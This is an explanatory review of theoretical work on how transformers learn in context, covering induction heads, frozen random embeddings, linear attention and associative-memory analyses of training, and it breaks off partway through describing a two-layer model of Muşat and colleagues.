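# Simplified transformers with frozen or linear parts as tools for studying in-context learning

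## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer that theorists simplify

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input and use it to make predictions, without changing its weights. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, are notably good at this. Suppose a novel introduces a character named Ilse Tarrant, a name absent from the training data. When "Ilse" appears again a page later, the model gives "Tarrant" a high probability as the next word. The input has the form "... A B ... A", where each letter stands for a token (a word or piece of a word), and the model continues it with B.

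Other predictions come from associations stored in the model's weights during training. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" this way, which is called in-weights learning. In ordinary text, in-context and in-weights learning often lead to the same prediction, so an experiment has to separate them. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one more character to label. Their test of in-context learning used characters absent from training and assigned the labels 0 and 1 afresh in each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. Their test of in-weights learning kept the training labels but left the queried character out of the context. When all characters were equally common,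 models that did better on one test did worse on the other. A skewed distribution, with a few frequent characters and many rare ones, let a single model have both abilities. The balance can also shift during training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes a simple theoretical model in which in-context learning first emerges and later fades, as training supplies enough examples of rare classes for the weights to store them.

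Nobody designs a language model's architecture or training objective for in-context learning. To explain how gradient descent produces it, theorists want equations for the weights throughout training, but they can't derive them for an ordinary transformer. So they study transformers with some parts removed, frozen at random values or made linear. How far their explanations apply to ordinary transformers depends on what those parts do when they are left intact.

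### Attention and feed-forward layers

A transformer turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Call the sum at position $t$ $x_t$. An attention layer mixes in information from earlier positions. The equation below follows Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, with the usual scaling factor added:

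$$x'_t = W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp\!\big(x_s^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\!\big(x_r^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the current token, and the key matrix $W_K$ acts on every token up to and including it. The dot product of the two results is a score for how well position $s$ matches position $t$. Softmax, the ratio of exponentials on the right, turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ts}$ that sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the layer copies from the positions it weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$ and pushing nearly all the weight onto one position early in training.

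The layer adds $x'_t$ to $x_t$, so the old content stays available. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_2\, \phi(W_1 x_t)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces a score for every word in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Ordinary transformers also rescale the vectors between layers and run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices.

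### The induction head

Two attention layers are enough to continue "... A B ... A" with B. In the first layer, a head at each position uses only the position vectors to put nearly all its weight on the previous position. It then copies that token's content into the current position, so the vector at B holds both B and a transformed copy of A. In the second layer, the head at the final A scores all earlier positions, and B's position scores highest because it holds a copy of A. The head copies B from that position and raises B's probability.

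*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single attention layer has no basis for attending from the final A to B, because before attention mixes information across positions, the vectors there share no information that an attention score could use. Bietti and colleagues generated text in which a few trigger tokens each had one fixed successor within a sequence but a different one in the next. A two-layer transformer predicted those successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

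*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's probability. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text, and argued that induction heads account for most of it. The evidence was causal for small attention-only models, where switching the heads off removed much of the ability, but mostly correlational for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the switching-off test. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences, while removing an equal number of other heads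 had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model performed much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. A theory of how induction heads form would therefore explain a good part of in-context learning, though probably not all of it.

### What makes training hard to analyse

A transformer's forward pass is simple arithmetic, but tracking its weights through training is harder because gradient descent changes them all together and the effect of each change depends on the others.

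Products of trained matrices are one cause. The scores depend on $W_K^\top W_Q$, so the gradient for the key matrix contains the query matrix and the reverse. A case with two numbers shows what this does. Let the score be $kq$, the target 1 and the loss $\tfrac12(1-kq)^2$, and start both numbers at a small value $\varepsilon$. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) the product $m = kq$ obeys

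$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(1-m)$$

so it barely moves for a time of about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and then rises quickly. Train $m$ directly as one number and the equation becomes $dm/dt = 1-m$, with no plateau at all. A transformer multiplies many more factors than two: the value and output matrices multiply the attention weights, and the second layer works on whatever the first has produced.

Softmax also complicates the analysis because raising one position's score lowers the weights of all the others. The derivative of weight $a_s$ with respect to score $r$ is $a_s(\mathbb{1}\{s=r\} - a_r)$. Theorists also need to average gradients over random inputs, and the average of a ratio of exponentials rarely has a closed form.

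Training also changes the embeddings. Suppose the key matrix has learned to match the vector for "Ilse". If training then shifts that vector, the match weakens and the key matrix has to adjust. Its adjustments in turn affect how the vector is updated.

### The standard simplifications

Each of the usual simplifications goes at one of these difficulties, or at the randomness of training itself.

| Simplification | Difficulty it removes |
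|---|---|
| Freeze the embeddings at random values | Inputs to attention no longer move during training. In high dimension random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the associations in a weight matrix are easy to read off |
| Fix the query matrix to the identity, or merge query and key into one trained matrix | The product $W_K^\top W_Q$ becomes a single matrix |
| Drop softmax | Positions stop competing for weight, and averages over the data become averages of polynomials, which have exact formulas for Gaussian inputs |
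| Make the feed-forward layer linear, or remove it | The function $\phi$ and the product of $W_1$ and $W_2$ disappear |
| Start the trained weights from zero | The random draw of starting weights no longer affects the result |
| Use the population loss | Sampling noise disappears, and any symmetry of the data becomes an exact symmetry of the gradient |

Researchers combine these simplifications to suit their question. Bietti and colleagues keep softmax but freeze the embeddings and fix the query matrices. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) proves a result for one layer with softmax, a merged query-key matrix, a linear feed-forward layer, zero initialization and population loss. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) calls merging the query and key matrices a widely used technique. It appears in work that keeps softmax, such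 as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), as well as in work that removes it. People who build practical models avoid merging because, as Muşat and colleagues note, one large matrix takes more computation than two narrow ones.

Papers mostly justify these simplifications by convenience. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) adopts linear attention "for theoretical tractability", which is not evidence that it behaves like the attention used in practice. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) add an empirical reason, citing earlier work in which linear attention reproduced key features of how practical transformers train. Muşat and colleagues give the usual defence of starting from zero weights, that it approximates starting from small random ones. This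 approximation can fail completely. In the two-number example, weights that start at exactly zero never change. The linear attention model of Zhang and colleagues has the same kind of fixed point, so they start from small nonzero weights. The model of Muşat and colleagues can start at zero because its final matrix receives a useful gradient even while attention is still uniform.

### Linear attention is not linear, and frozen is not lazy

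Without softmax, and with the query and key matrices merged into $W_{KQ}$, the attention output for a query token $x_q$ is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} W_V x_n \,\big(x_n^\top W_{KQ}\, x_q\big)$$

where $N$ is the context length. Each term contains $x_n$ twice and $x_q$ once, so the output is cubic in the input: double every vector and it grows eightfold. The name "linear attention" refers only to the scores, which the layer uses directly. The model is nonlinear in its weights too, as Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, stress, because $W_V$ multiplies $W_{KQ}$.

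Training becomes linear when that last product is removed. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, fix the value matrix to the identity and train only the merged matrix. Gradient flow on the vector $\sigma$ of trained entries then reduces to $d\sigma/dt = -A\sigma + b$, where $A$ and $b$ depend only on the training data and the strength of the weight penalty. This equation can be solved exactly for every moment of training, even though the prediction remains cubic in the input.

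A similar confusion surrounds freezing. A model with most of its weights frozen may sound like a case of "lazy" training, which theorists know well and regard as a poor account of how practical networks learn. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define the term precisely. Write $h(w)$ for the model's output at weights $w$, and approximate it around the starting weights $w_0$ by

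$$\bar h(w) = h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)(w - w_0)$$

where $Dh$ is the derivative with respect to the weights. Training is lazy when the model and this approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops. The model then behaves as a kernel method, a linear fit on features that were already set at the start. For squared loss with target $y^*$, laziness follows whenever

$$\kappa = \|h(w_0) - y^*\|\, \frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

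In their experiments convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, performed worse when trained this way.

The definition depends on whether the trained weights multiply each other, not on whether other weights are frozen. In the earlier example of the score $kq$, with both numbers starting at 0.1, $\kappa$ is about 50 and the derivative grows tenfold before training ends, so the approximation at the start soon fails. Adding any number of frozen weights around the pair would not change that. By contrast, the output of Bai and Huang's model is linear in the trained weights, so $D^2h$ is zero and the approximation is exact, even though no weights are frozen at random. Bietti and colleagues make the same point about their model, in which the embeddings are random and frozen but the trained matrices still interact strongly.

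### Three test tasks

Most of the theory uses three artificial tasks. In each, the rule the model must learn changes from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot store the answer in its weights.

Recall of paired items is the task closest to the pattern "... A B ... A". In Muşat and colleagues' version, the input lists $N$ items, each followed by its label, then repeats one of the items, and the model has to output that item's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence. The context length is the number of pairs, and a perfect answer needs one exact match, to find the item's earlier occurrence, and one copy, of its label.

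A Markov chain calls for counting as well. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, draw a new table of transition probabilities for every sequence, usually over two or three symbols, and generate the sequence from it. The model predicts the next symbol. If the current symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with a known successor, and $j$ was that successor $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate of the probability of $j$ is

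$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

with $k$ the number of symbols. Theorists call this the bigram strategy. A cruder unigram strategy counts how often each symbol occurs and ignores the order. Because the data are random, even a perfect model keeps making errors, which is closer to language than exact recall.

Linear regression asks for estimation. Each sequence has a hidden vector $w$, and the context contains $N$ examples $(x_n, y_n)$ with $y_n = w^\top x_n$. Given a new $x_q$, the model predicts $w^\top x_q$. Statisticians know the good procedures here, among them least squares and gradient descent, so one can ask which of them a trained model resembles. Zhao shows why attention suits the task. A single step of gradient descent from zero, with step size $\eta$, predicts

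$$\hat y_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{n} y_n \,(x_n^\top x_q)$$

which is a sum of labels weighted by similarity to the query, and linear attention can compute exactly that. (Training on this task leads linear attention to an approximate form of least squares.)

The regression task has drawn two fair objections. Edelman and colleagues observe that learning from clearly separated inputs and outputs is only a special case of using patterns in context. Sander and colleagues object to the usual format, which stacks $x_n$ and $y_n$ into a single token. In text, an example and its answer are at different positions, and a transformer's first layer is not guaranteed to join them. The recall task needs two layers because it also puts them at different positions.

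### What a model can represent, what training finds, and how fast

Theorems about these models make three kinds of claims, which are easy to confuse. A claim about representation is that suitable weights exist. Edelman and colleagues prove such a claim by writing down weights that let a two-layer transformer compute the bigram counts, without training the model. General theorems that transformers can approximate almost any continuous map from sequences to sequences are also claims about representation. Zhao warns that these theorems do not establish whether gradient descent will reach the required weights.

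The softmax-free model of Edelman and colleagues can represent both the unigram and the bigram strategy with simple weights, so what it can represent does not determine which one it learns. In their experiments, both this model and a two-layer transformer with softmax learned the bigram strategy. The transformer stayed near the unigram strategy for a long time before its loss dropped again, while the simplified model spent much less time there, if any.

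Muşat and colleagues prove that, when only three numbers are trained under gradient flow, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context. Such a rate can depend on the parameterization and initial values of the weights, as in the two-number example.

A simplification that is harmless for one claim can be decisive for another. Fixing the query matrix to the identity doesn't limit what a full-sized attention head can represent, since the key matrix alone can equal any product $W_K^\top W_Q$, but it can still change how the model trains. Zhang and colleagues show that merged and separate key and query matrices can express the same functions given enough heads, yet the loss falls in one abrupt drop with the merged form and can fall in several with the separate one. Starting from zero weights and using the population loss affect only training.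 Dropping softmax can affect both representation and training. Edelman and colleagues construct weights for the full transformer that rely on softmax to concentrate the first layer's attention on the previous token. Their simplified model instead trains a separate number for every distance back in the sequence.

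## Frozen random embeddings and an identity query matrix

The simplified model of Bietti and colleagues keeps softmax and the two attention layers that an induction head needs. Only four of its matrices are trained, and each has a single function, so the researchers could write down in advance what each matrix should contain and check during training how much of that content was present.

### Strings with redrawn successors

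The training data are strings of characters, with a context length of $N = 256$ characters. To generate them, Bietti and colleagues measured how often each of the 65 characters in tiny Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's text, follows each of the others, and sampled from those frequencies. Trigger characters instead have successors that change from string to string. The team usually drew these successors uniformly from all 65 characters, and either used the same triggers in every string or drew new ones for each.

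Predicting the characters in each string requires both in-weights and in-context learning. After an ordinary character, the best prediction is based on how often each character follows it in Shakespeare, which the paper calls the global bigram. After a trigger, the correct prediction is the character that followed that trigger earlier in the string. The character after a trigger's first appearance can't be predicted, so in-context accuracy counts only later appearances.

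### Frozen, fixed and trained parts

| Part | Treatment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Token, position and output embeddings | Frozen | Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and nobody has to follow the learning of representations |
| Query matrices in both layers | Fixed to the identity | The product $W_K^\top W_Q$ is redundant, and without it the score is a direct lookup in $W_K$ |
| $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$ | Frozen | A random matrix turns a vector into a new, nearly perpendicular one |
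| Key matrices $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ | Trained | They determine where each layer attends |
| Second-layer output matrix $W_O^2$ | Trained | Copied content has to become a prediction |
| Feed-forward layer $W_F$, after the second attention layer only | Linear, trained | It is a plausible place for the global bigrams |
| Normalization and additional heads | Removed | Small models train stably without normalization, and one head per layer is enough |

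The frozen value and output matrices label copied characters. The first layer copies A to B's position as $\Phi w_E(A)$, where $\Phi = W_O^1 W_V^1$ and $w_E(k)$ is the embedding of character $k$. This vector is nearly perpendicular to $w_E(B)$, so later matrices can respond to one and not the other. Fixing the query matrices also changes how fast the key matrices train, as the two-number example suggests.

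### Weight matrices as associative memories

An associative memory is a weight matrix read as a list of stored pairs. To store the pairs $(u_1, v_1), \dots, (u_M, v_M)$, add up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{M} v_k u_k^\top$$

To ask whether $W$ links input $u_i$ to output $v_j$, compute the score

$$v_j^\top W u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{M} (v_j^\top v_k)(u_k^\top u_i)$$

With perpendicular vectors of length one, the score is exactly 1 for a stored pair and 0 for any other. But the model has width 128, which allows only 128 mutually perpendicular vectors, and it needs 256 for positions alone. Random vectors are close enough to perpendicular and to length one. If each entry is Gaussian with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the width, a vector's squared length is about 1, and the dot product of two different vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, or 0.09 at width 128.

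Take $d = 128$ and store 65 pairs, one for each character. For a stored pair the term $k = i$ contributes about 1. For a wrong pair, two of the 65 terms multiply a number near 1 by a chance overlap of variance $1/128$, and the other 63 multiply two chance overlaps. The variances add up to

$$\frac{2}{128} + \frac{63}{128^2} \approx 0.0195$$

so a wrong pair scores 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The highest of the 64 wrong scores for a given input is then typically about a third. The right score fluctuates too, by about 0.19, mostly because the lengths of the vectors vary, but it still wins almost every time. Storing 255 pairs, as the first layer must do for positions, raises the standard deviation for wrong pairs only to about 0.18.

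Gradient descent produces matrices of this form. Suppose $W$ alone has to predict the next character from the current one, $z$. With output embeddings $w_U(k)$, the rows of the unembedding matrix, Bietti and colleagues show that the gradient of the population loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat p(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\Big]$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability and $p$ the true one. Each step adds outer products of output and input embeddings, with positive weight wherever the model's probability is too low. The random starting value of $W$ hardly matters, because its score for any particular pair is close to zero. This reading relies on frozen embeddings, which keep early pairs valid.

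In a transformer, the input to $W$ is usually a sum of embeddings for the character, its position and whatever attention has copied. The gradient depends only on the average input for each answer. If the position is unrelated to the answer, the average position embedding is the same for every answer and cancels. One idealized gradient step is then enough to store the character pairs without storing the positions.

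### Three matrices that make an induction head

Bietti and colleagues write the induction head as three sums of outer products:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{N} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k} w_E(k)\,\big(\Phi w_E(k)\big)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k} w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top$$

Here $p_t$ is the embedding of position $t$. In a string "... A B ... A", $W_K^1$ makes B's position attend to the one before it, $W_K^2$ matches the final A with the copy $\Phi w_E(A)$ at B's position, and $W_O^2$ turns the copied $W_V^2 w_E(B)$ into a high score for B. The feed-forward matrix likewise stores the Shakespeare frequencies as a sum of terms $w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$, each weighted by the logarithm of the probability that $j$ follows $i$.

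The scale of these matrices matters because of softmax. If the right position scores 1 and the other 255 score 0, the right position gets only about 1% of the attention. Multiplying the key matrix by ten raises that share to about 99%, ignoring noise. So training has to store the correct pairs and also give them large enough weights.

The sum in $W_K^2$ runs over the characters that can be triggers, so this induction head works only for those characters. In a fuller two-layer transformer trained with the same triggers in every string, the induction head also responded only to the triggers. With random triggers, it responded to any repeated character, and the model usually predicted the copied character over those favored by the Shakespeare frequencies.

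### The output matrix learns first

Bietti and colleagues tracked each matrix with recall probes. For the input-output pairs a matrix should store, a recall probe measures how often the trained matrix, given the input, scores the intended output highest among all candidates. For the feed-forward layer, they instead measured how far its predictions, taken alone, were from the Shakespeare frequencies. A recall probe tests only the pairs its designer chose, so a matrix with perfect recall may also store other things.

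One set of experiments removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on predictions after repeated triggers, and froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. With $W_O^2$ frozen, the key matrices learned nothing. With the key matrices frozen, $W_O^2$ learned its pairs, but the model's accuracy stayed poor. $W_K^2$ learned more easily with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ did with $W_K^2$ frozen, but training both together worked better than freezing either one.

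The gradients explain this order. Attending to B helps only if the model can turn what it copies there into a prediction of B, so the useful part of the gradient for $W_K^2$ depends on $W_O^2$. The gradient for $W_O^2$ depends less on $W_K^2$. Before the key matrices have learned anything, attention is almost uniform and the second layer outputs an average of the whole string. That average is a poor basis for prediction, but it always contains the right answer, because the trigger's successor has already appeared. Other characters are no more common than usual, so over many strings the correct character's surplus is enough for $W_O^2$ to learn its pairs.

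$W_K^2$ can likewise learn before the first layer attends to the right place. Under uniform attention, the first layer gives each position an average of everything up to that position. The trigger has no weight in this average at earlier positions, a weight of about $1/t$ at the position just after it, and less weight further along. Its weight is therefore largest, on average, near the successor.

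When all the matrices, including the feed-forward layer, were trained together, the model learned the global bigrams first. The probe for $W_O^2$ also rose early, but in-context accuracy improved little until the model had also learned the key matrices. Late in training, the probes for $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ got slightly worse. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer had started to use the induction head's output, which their list of expected pairs did not account for.

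In-context learning was slower when strings had fewer triggers or when only rare characters served as constant triggers. In both cases, the probes suggested that the slowdown came from $W_O^2$, since the data contained fewer trigger successors to learn from. Random triggers also slowed learning, because $W_K^2$ had to store many more characters. Models trained on uniformly drawn successors also did well when test successors followed the Shakespeare frequencies. However, models trained on Shakespeare-like successors lost accuracy on uniform ones, probably because the feed-forward layer already predicted many of their training examples and left little error for the induction head to reduce.

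### Three gradient steps

The paper's main theorem is that three gradient steps can build the induction head, first on $W_O^2$, then on $W_K^2$, and then on $W_K^1$. The proof tracks the scores of right and wrong pairs. Let $V$ be the number of characters and $\eta$ the step size.

After the step on $W_O^2$, a copied character's score for itself is about $\eta/(VN)$, and its score for any other character is smaller by a factor of about $V$. The step on $W_K^2$ then gives a trigger and its own labelled copy a score proportional to at least $1/N$, with an error of at most order $N/V$. After the step on $W_K^1$, the score between position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is proportional to

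$$\frac{1}{t}\left\{ P(t_q = t-1)\left(\mathbb{1}\{s = t-1\} - \frac{1}{t}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{V}\right)\right\}$$

where $t_q$ is the position at which the trigger first appears. The previous position gets the highest score, as it should. All these scores are small, and after the first two steps the model still predicts almost at random. Large step sizes are what make the attention sharp.

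The theorem depends on many idealizations:

- Each string has one trigger, which appears exactly twice, and the loss counts only the prediction after its second appearance.
- Characters, triggers and successors are all uniformly distributed, and there is no feed-forward layer.
- The trained matrices start from zero and take one step each on the population loss, in an order the researchers chose.
- The width is large enough to neglect overlaps between random vectors, which the proof doesn't bound in detail.
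- For the step on $W_K^2$, queries and values contain only the original embeddings, and keys only the first layer's output.
- For the step on $W_K^1$, a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax, while the first layer uses positions only for its scores and characters only for its values.

The error term for $W_K^2$ adds the condition that $1/N$ exceed $N/V$, which means the vocabulary must be larger than the square of the context length. In the experiments, the vocabulary was 65 and the square of the context length was 65,536. The theorem's guarantees therefore don't cover the experiments, and it explains them only by analogy. The bound is crude by the paper's own account, and training worked anyway. The theorem also doesn't prove that joint training follows the same order. The evidence for that comes from the 300-step experiments and the probes, and it applies only to this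 model, so ordinary transformers need their own freezing tests.

### What the frozen parts rule out

A linear feed-forward layer cannot give a combination of tokens a meaning of its own. It maps $u_A + u_C$ to $Wu_A + Wu_C$, so each token's contribution to the output does not depend on the other tokens. Suppose the layer should output X for the pairs {A, C} and {B, D}, and Y for {A, D} and {B, C}. X's score minus Y's score is a sum of one number per token. The first two pairs require the sum over all four tokens to be positive, and the other two require the same sum to be negative. A linear layer therefore cannot produce the correct output for all four pairs, but a nonlinear layer can.

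Trained embeddings can hold knowledge about tokens, and freezing them at random values rules this out. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, all such knowledge therefore has to be in the matrices. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to memorize random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 facts per subject, trained embeddings gave perfect recall at width 128, while frozen ones needed at least 512. The trained embedding of a subject was roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the feed-forward layer selected the requested attribute. When the researchers gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a new set of facts, the unchanged feed-forward layer retrieved many of them without further training. So the layer had learned how to select a fact, and the facts were in the embeddings. In the earlier model,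 which Bietti also co-authored, the feed-forward layer stored knowledge instead.

Transformers with frozen embeddings may be unable to learn some tasks. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had transformers memorize a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. Given the last node of a path, the model had to name the first, which takes up to ten lookups in a row if each connection is stored as a pair. With trained embeddings, the model did this with up to 100% accuracy on paths held out from training, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Training had given nodes on the same path similar embeddings, so the model could find the first node with a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups. With frozen embeddings, the model still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. The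 researchers call this preliminary evidence, since the training setup can also cause a negative result.

On smaller graphs, the same setup could memorize the connections with its embeddings frozen. Wide models stored the connections this way within two gradient steps, but took about 100 steps to form the geometric arrangement. An analysis of the first few steps, like the three-step theorem, would therefore miss the geometric arrangement even if the model's embeddings were trainable.

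These results concern in-weights learning, so they are a bigger problem for the account of the global bigrams than for that of the induction head. Uniformly drawn successors have no lasting relation to their triggers for trained embeddings to encode. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) supports the distinction by finding that lookup-style storage describes models well when the relations to be learned are symmetric. Shakespeare's spelling is not symmetric in this way. Different vowels, for example, are followed by similar sets of letters, and trained embeddings could use that similarity.

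### Restoring the missing parts

In an appendix, Bietti and colleagues trained all parameters, including the embeddings, in a fuller model with normalization and a nonlinear feed-forward layer instead of a linear one. Loss, in-context accuracy and recall probes changed during training much as they did in the simplified model. This is the paper's best evidence that its account doesn't depend on the freezing, though the fuller model still had only two layers and was trained on the same artificial strings.

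The account became harder to check with four heads per layer. One first-layer head still accounted for most of the attention to previous characters, but the induction step was spread over several second-layer heads, so no single matrix held the content that a probe would detect.

The paper offers calculations for other parts. A product of two matrices can store the same pairs as one matrix, and a single gradient step on each factor, taken separately, produces roughly the right product. Normalization shrinks the update for a pair that the matrix already stores, which could even out how strongly it stores frequent and rare pairs, though this should have little effect in the first steps. A nonlinear layer with a threshold can filter out the noise from overlapping vectors and also store combinations of tokens. The paper leaves open whether training finds such combinations.

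### Late positions, shortcuts and joint training

Because of the factor $1/t$ in the last step of the theorem, attention to the previous token should be weak late in the string. Late first appearances are also rare, which weakens it further. A character that makes up 1/65 of the text first appears after position 128 in only about 14% of strings. Bietti and colleagues had already seen $W_K^1$ learn early positions much faster. Wang and Sato (2025) followed up on this effect in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, where a model trained on strings of length 256 still lacked most of the previous-position pairs beyond position 128.

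Wang and Sato replaced the absolute position vectors with relative ones, which encode how far back a token is. A single vector for "one step back" then serves every position, and the same three-step analysis predicts equally strong attention everywhere. Over 90% of the intended pairs formed. They also trained models on strings of length 128 and evaluated them at length 256. With absolute positions, the attention score for the previous token fell from 0.55 to 0.20 and accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. With relative positions, the score stayed above 0.93 and accuracy rose from 87% to 90%. The weakness at late positions thus came from the choice of position vectors, not from induction heads in general. In this model, however, relative positions make $W_K^1$ pair "one step back" with each token seen in training, so the mechanism fails on new tokens.

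The same paper works out how in-context and global knowledge combine. If the current token is $q$, and $q$ has been followed by $v$ in a share $s(v)$ of its earlier appearances, the score of $v$ is approximately

$$\log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\, s(v)$$

where $\pi$ is the global bigram probability and $\tau$ the strength of $W_O^2$. Say $q$ was followed three times by $v$ and once by $w$, while the global probabilities are 0.01 for $v$ and 0.1 for $w$. The context favours $v$ by $0.5\tau$ and global knowledge favours $w$ by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, so $v$ wins if $\tau$ exceeds 4.6. In a test with names of capitals, each followed by two competing words, the model's preference switched when the two were about equally frequent in the context, as the formula predicts. It sometimes gave an answer from global knowledge instead.

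Whether training arrives at an induction head at all depends on the data. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a one-layer model that receives the previous token as part of its input. In their training strings the trigger's two appearances were always spaced so that the answer was in the middle. A model could therefore copy from the middle position without looking at the trigger, and fail as soon as the spacing changed. They proved that one gradient step on the value matrix and one on the merged query-key matrix lead to the shortcut or to the induction head depending on the ratio

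$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of irrelevant tokens before each appearance of the trigger and $q_\ell$ is its probability. If all strings have the same $\ell$, $R$ is 1. If $\ell$ is uniform between 10 and 19, $R$ is about 0.14, and between 10 and 109 it is about 0.04. The model learns the induction head when $R$ is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers, because each trigger's signal gets weaker as their number grows while the positional signal does not. Kawata and colleagues also proved a version for finite training data, which the three-step theorem does not cover. The number of strings this version requires can grow as fast as the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

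All these proofs are for models trained one matrix at a time. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out competition between mechanisms. They keep the embeddings and the value and output matrices fixed, merge the query and key matrices, and train everything else together. For a two-layer model, they prove that the trained weights stay within a 28-dimensional space if they start there. Training mostly uses four of these dimensions. Three correspond to the matrices $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ of the induction head, and the fourth stores memorized pairs.

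The memorized pairs come first, as the global bigrams did, and they slow down the rest. Once they are in place, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of tokens too rare to memorize and $f_v$ the share of common tokens whose successor in the string differs from the memorized one. With both at 0.1, the induction head receives about a fifth of the gradient it would get without memorization. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long context multiplies the gradient by about $b$. The proof covers only weights that start inside the 28-dimensional space. In the experiments, weights that started at random moved towards it during training, but why they do so remains unproved.

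## A two-layer model whose training reduces to three numbers

Muşat and colleagues train all the weights of a two-layer model together, whereas the three-step theorem for the frozen-embedding model assumes that one matrix is trained per step, in a preset order. They prove that the symmetry of the data links nearly all the weights to one another, leaving 19 numbers free to change, and their experiments suggest that three of these account for what the model learns. The equations for the three are simple enough to show the order in which they grow and how long each takes.

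### The task and the architecture

The team first trained a fuller transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices but no feed-forward layers, on the recall task with eight pairs drawn from 32 tokens. After 300 training steps, they computed the attention score for every pair of token and position vectors. In each layer, one simple pattern dominated, and the patterns together formed an induction head.

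The simplified model is built to contain these patterns and little else. Its input has $N$ pairs of random vectors of dimension $D$, an item $a_i$ and a label $b_i$. Each token also carries a position vector, which sits beside its content:

$$x_{2i-1} = [\,a_i \mid p_i\,], \qquad x_{2i} = [\,b_i \mid Mp_i\,], \qquad x_{2N+1} = [\,a_q \mid 0\,]$$

The fixed matrix $M$ swaps the two halves of a vector. It gives every label the same relation to its own item, which the first layer can learn to use. The last token repeats one of the items without a position vector, and the model has to output $b_q$. With the inputs as the rows of $X$ and $\sigma$ for softmax over the permitted positions, the model is

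$$H_1 = [\,X \mid \sigma(XW_1X^\top)X\,], \qquad H_2 = [\,H_1 \mid \sigma(H_1W_2H_1^\top)H_1\,], \qquad Y = H_2W_3$$

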